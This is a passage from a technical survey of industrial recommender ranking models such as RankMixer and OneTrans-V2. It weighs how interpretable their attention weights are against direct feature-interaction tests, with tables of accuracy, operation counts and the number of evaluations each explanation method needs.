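Industrial rankers have hundreds of features and must return results within milliseconds, and some developers have dropped attention between features altogether. *RankMixer* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that ranks videos for all users of Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app in China. The model packs more than 300 features into 16 or 32 vectors, called tokens, and then swaps pieces of the tokens according to a fixed rule. Given two tokens (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the rule produces (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂). Each new token then goes through its own feedforward network, where the features can interact.

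The stated reasons for using fixed mixing instead of self-attention are that an inner product between a user's identity and a video's identity compares vectors from unrelated spaces, each with a huge number of possible values, and that moving the table of attention weights in and out of memory slows the hardware down. Replacing the fixed mixing with self-attention lowered AUC by 0.03 per cent and increased the number of parameters by 16 per cent and the number of operations by 71.8 per cent. Removing the mixing step without replacing it lowered AUC by 0.50 per cent. The tokens evidently need to exchange information, but in this model it made little difference whether learned weights controlled the exchange.

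It would be wrong to conclude that attention is always the expensive part. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMixer-Large*, compared models of roughly 500 million parameters on Douyin's shopping data, including an in-house model that applies attention to a small number of grouped tokens:

| Model | Gain in AUC over the feedforward network | Trillions of operations per batch |
|---|---|---|
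| Feedforward network | – | 125.1 |
| AutoInt | 0.75% | 138.6 |
| Attention between grouped tokens | 0.81% | 4.5 |
| RankMixer | 0.84% | 4.6 |

Attention between grouped tokens needed no more operations than RankMixer and was almost as accurate. The feedforward network used no attention but needed nearly as many operations as AutoInt. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low operation counts to giving each token its own network. Grouping the features also keeps the number of attention scores small.

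Operation counts are an unreliable guide to speed. The largest version of RankMixer uses about 20 times as many operations as the model it replaced, yet it responds in 14.3 milliseconds instead of 14.5. It uses 45 per cent of the processors' theoretical capacity, up from 4.5 per cent, and half-precision numbers double that capacity. Similarly, a small attention layer that uses the hardware badly might take almost as long with one query as with 39, so only timing it would show how much faster the 3.8-fold saving in operations makes it.

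Other developers have tried to replace attention between features with methods that need less computation. Wang and Yang (2026), in *HeMix*, built one for Alibaba whose computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and *HubMixer* (2026) routes information between features through a few learned hubs. But attention is still used in production. *LazUnirec* (2026) lists several recent ranking models built on Transformers, and *EASformer* (2026) reports that one of them, HyFormer, was already in service on the app-ranking platform where EASformer was tested. ByteDance itself deployed *OneTrans-V2* (2026), which keeps attention among feature tokens. It raised the value of goods sold by 9.74 per cent and, on the same hardware, handled 3.2 times as many requests as the system it replaced, although much of that efficiency comes from encoding each user's history once and reusing it.

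*UniRank* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 current models on five public datasets under the same conditions. The most accurate model changed from one dataset to the next, and often from one task to another.

### What is left to read

Models like RankMixer have no attention weights between features to inspect. *UniMixer* (Ha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that RankMixer's mixing step amounts to multiplying the input by a permutation matrix, in which every row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The matrix is fixed before training and is the same for every user, so a heat map of it would show the engineers' design and nothing the model learned.

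In models that keep attention, grouping features into tokens makes the weights less specific, as it does in TabPFN. If 300 features share 16 tokens, each token holds about 19 features, and a weight between two tokens covers about 350 feature pairs. EASformer compresses everything except the user's history into three tokens.

OneTrans-V2 also lets each feature token attend only to the user's history, itself and earlier feature tokens. If the token containing gender comes before the one containing genre, the weight from gender to genre is always zero, even if the model combines the two features. An analyst would have to know the order of the tokens to avoid mistaking that zero for evidence that the features don't interact.

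Future models may not produce attention weights that add up to 1. Li and colleagues tested seven replacements for the softmax in the original OneTrans, and GELU performed best on average. It raised average AUC from 0.8548 to 0.8599 on a short-video dataset and from 0.8051 to 0.8089 on a shopping dataset. GELU weights can't be read as percentages, because they can be negative and need not add up to 1. Li and colleagues still recommend the softmax where speed matters, because fast software for it already exists.

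Ha and colleagues warn that when ordinary attention compares features of very different kinds, the sizes of the input vectors largely determine the weights early in training, while the query and key matrices are still random. The weights can then concentrate on a few tokens, and the softmax passes back little gradient to correct them. With very many features, the weights can instead become almost uniform. A sharp pattern might therefore be partly left over from the start of training, and retraining from several random starting points is one way to check.

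### The price of an explanation

If a model has usable attention weights, one ordinary prediction is enough to compute them. The other methods run the model again on altered inputs. Permutation importance for *n* features evaluates each case *n* + 1 times, once with the original data and once for each shuffled feature.

To compute mixed differences against a single baseline, the analyst runs the model on the baseline, with each feature switched on alone, and with each pair switched on together. With 39 features, that takes 1 + 39 + 741 = 781 evaluations. Testing only the pairs that include gender takes 1 + 39 + 38 = 78.

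| Method | Evaluations per case, *n* features | 39 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | n + 1 | 40 | 1,001 |
| Mixed differences, one feature with all others | 2n | 78 | 2,000 |
| Mixed differences, all pairs | n(n + 1)/2 + 1 | 781 | 500,501 |
| ArchDetect, all pairs | n(n + 1) + 2 | 1,562 | 1,001,002 |
| Shapley interactions, exact | 2ⁿ | 550 billion | about 10³⁰¹ |

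ArchDetect needs twice as many evaluations as plain mixed differences because it tests each pair in two settings of the other features. Exact Shapley interactions are infeasible to compute even for the Criteo dataset.

Attention weights need only a single evaluation of the model, but retrieving them can take a little extra work. Fused attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, get much of their speed from never writing the full table of weights to memory, and PyTorch's standard function for these kernels returns only the mixed vectors. An analyst who wants the weights has to recompute them from the queries and keys or run a slower version of the layer. This hardly matters for a few thousand cases, but storage can become a problem for larger samples. AutoInt's 9,126 weights per Criteo prediction take up about 36 kilobytes in 32-bit precision, so storing them for a million predictions would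 take about 36 gigabytes. Keeping only a running average avoids this storage but loses the variation from case to case.

Direct testing is fast on a dataset the size of Adult, despite the ratio of 781 to 1. Adult has 14 features, so testing gender with each of the others takes 28 evaluations per person, or about 1.4 million for everyone in the dataset. A network with layers of 64 and 32 units and four input numbers per feature takes around 5,700 multiplications per evaluation. The total is about 8 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds, so computing time is no reason to use attention weights instead at this size.

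An analyst can test every pair of features even in a very large recommender by using a sample of records. With 300 features, testing all pairs takes 45,151 evaluations per record, or about 45 million for 1,000 records. Training on a record takes more compute than evaluating it, so the audit would take less compute than training on 45 million records. By comparison, Zhu and colleagues describe logs that grow by trillions of records a day. A sample of 1,000 also gives fairly precise averages. If a pair's mixed difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, the standard error of its mean is about 0.03.

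Direct tests are too slow when every decision needs an immediate explanation. A system that has 14 milliseconds to rank a page of videos can't also evaluate thousands of altered inputs for each video. Attention weights would fit into that time, but their speed doesn't make them more accurate. A developer could run direct tests on a sample of past cases overnight and check whether the weights predict the results well enough to show to users.

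### Screening pairs before testing them

With 1,000 features, half a million evaluations per case is a real obstacle, so it makes sense to choose which pairs to test using a measure that needs less computation. Suppose an analyst takes the 100 pairs with the largest attention weights. They involve at most 200 features, so testing them takes at most 1 + 200 + 100 = 301 evaluations per case. The direct tests then rule out pairs that have large weights but whose effects merely add.

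Direct tests can't find an interacting pair if screening by attention weight has already excluded it. Suppose 10 of Criteo's 741 pairs interact and the analyst tests the 50 with the largest weights. If five of the ten are on the list, the tests confirm all five and the report contains no errors, but it omits half of the interactions. If the weights were unrelated to interactions, the list would contain fewer than one of the ten on average. Screening can miss pairs because a pair can interact strongly through a later ReLU while its attention weight is unremarkable.

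The analyst can estimate how many interactions the screen misses by also testing some randomly chosen pairs from outside the list. Even if 100 random pairs out of the remaining 691 show no interaction, as many as 18 of the other 591 could still interact, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If the random pairs interact about as often as the listed ones, attention is not helping and the analyst should drop it as a screen.

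The synthetic tests with TabPFN provide better evidence for using attention to screen single features. An analyst could keep the 20 features with the most attention and test every pair among them, which takes 211 evaluations per case. This would catch an interaction between two of those features even if the attention weight between them were small. It would still miss a feature that the model uses heavily but attends to little.

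Shuffling features is a slower screen than reading attention weights, but it has a firmer basis. If changing a feature never moves the log-odds by more than 0.01, whatever values the other features have, its mixed difference with any other feature can't exceed 0.02, because a mixed difference is the difference between two such changes. A small attention weight gives no similar bound. The analyst should record the changes in individual predictions as well as the loss in AUC, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in an overall score. A sample can only check the bound for the combinations of feature values it contains. With 1,000 features, shuffling each one and then testing all pairs among the 50 with the largest effects takes 2,277 evaluations per case, less than half a per cent of the number needed to test every pair.
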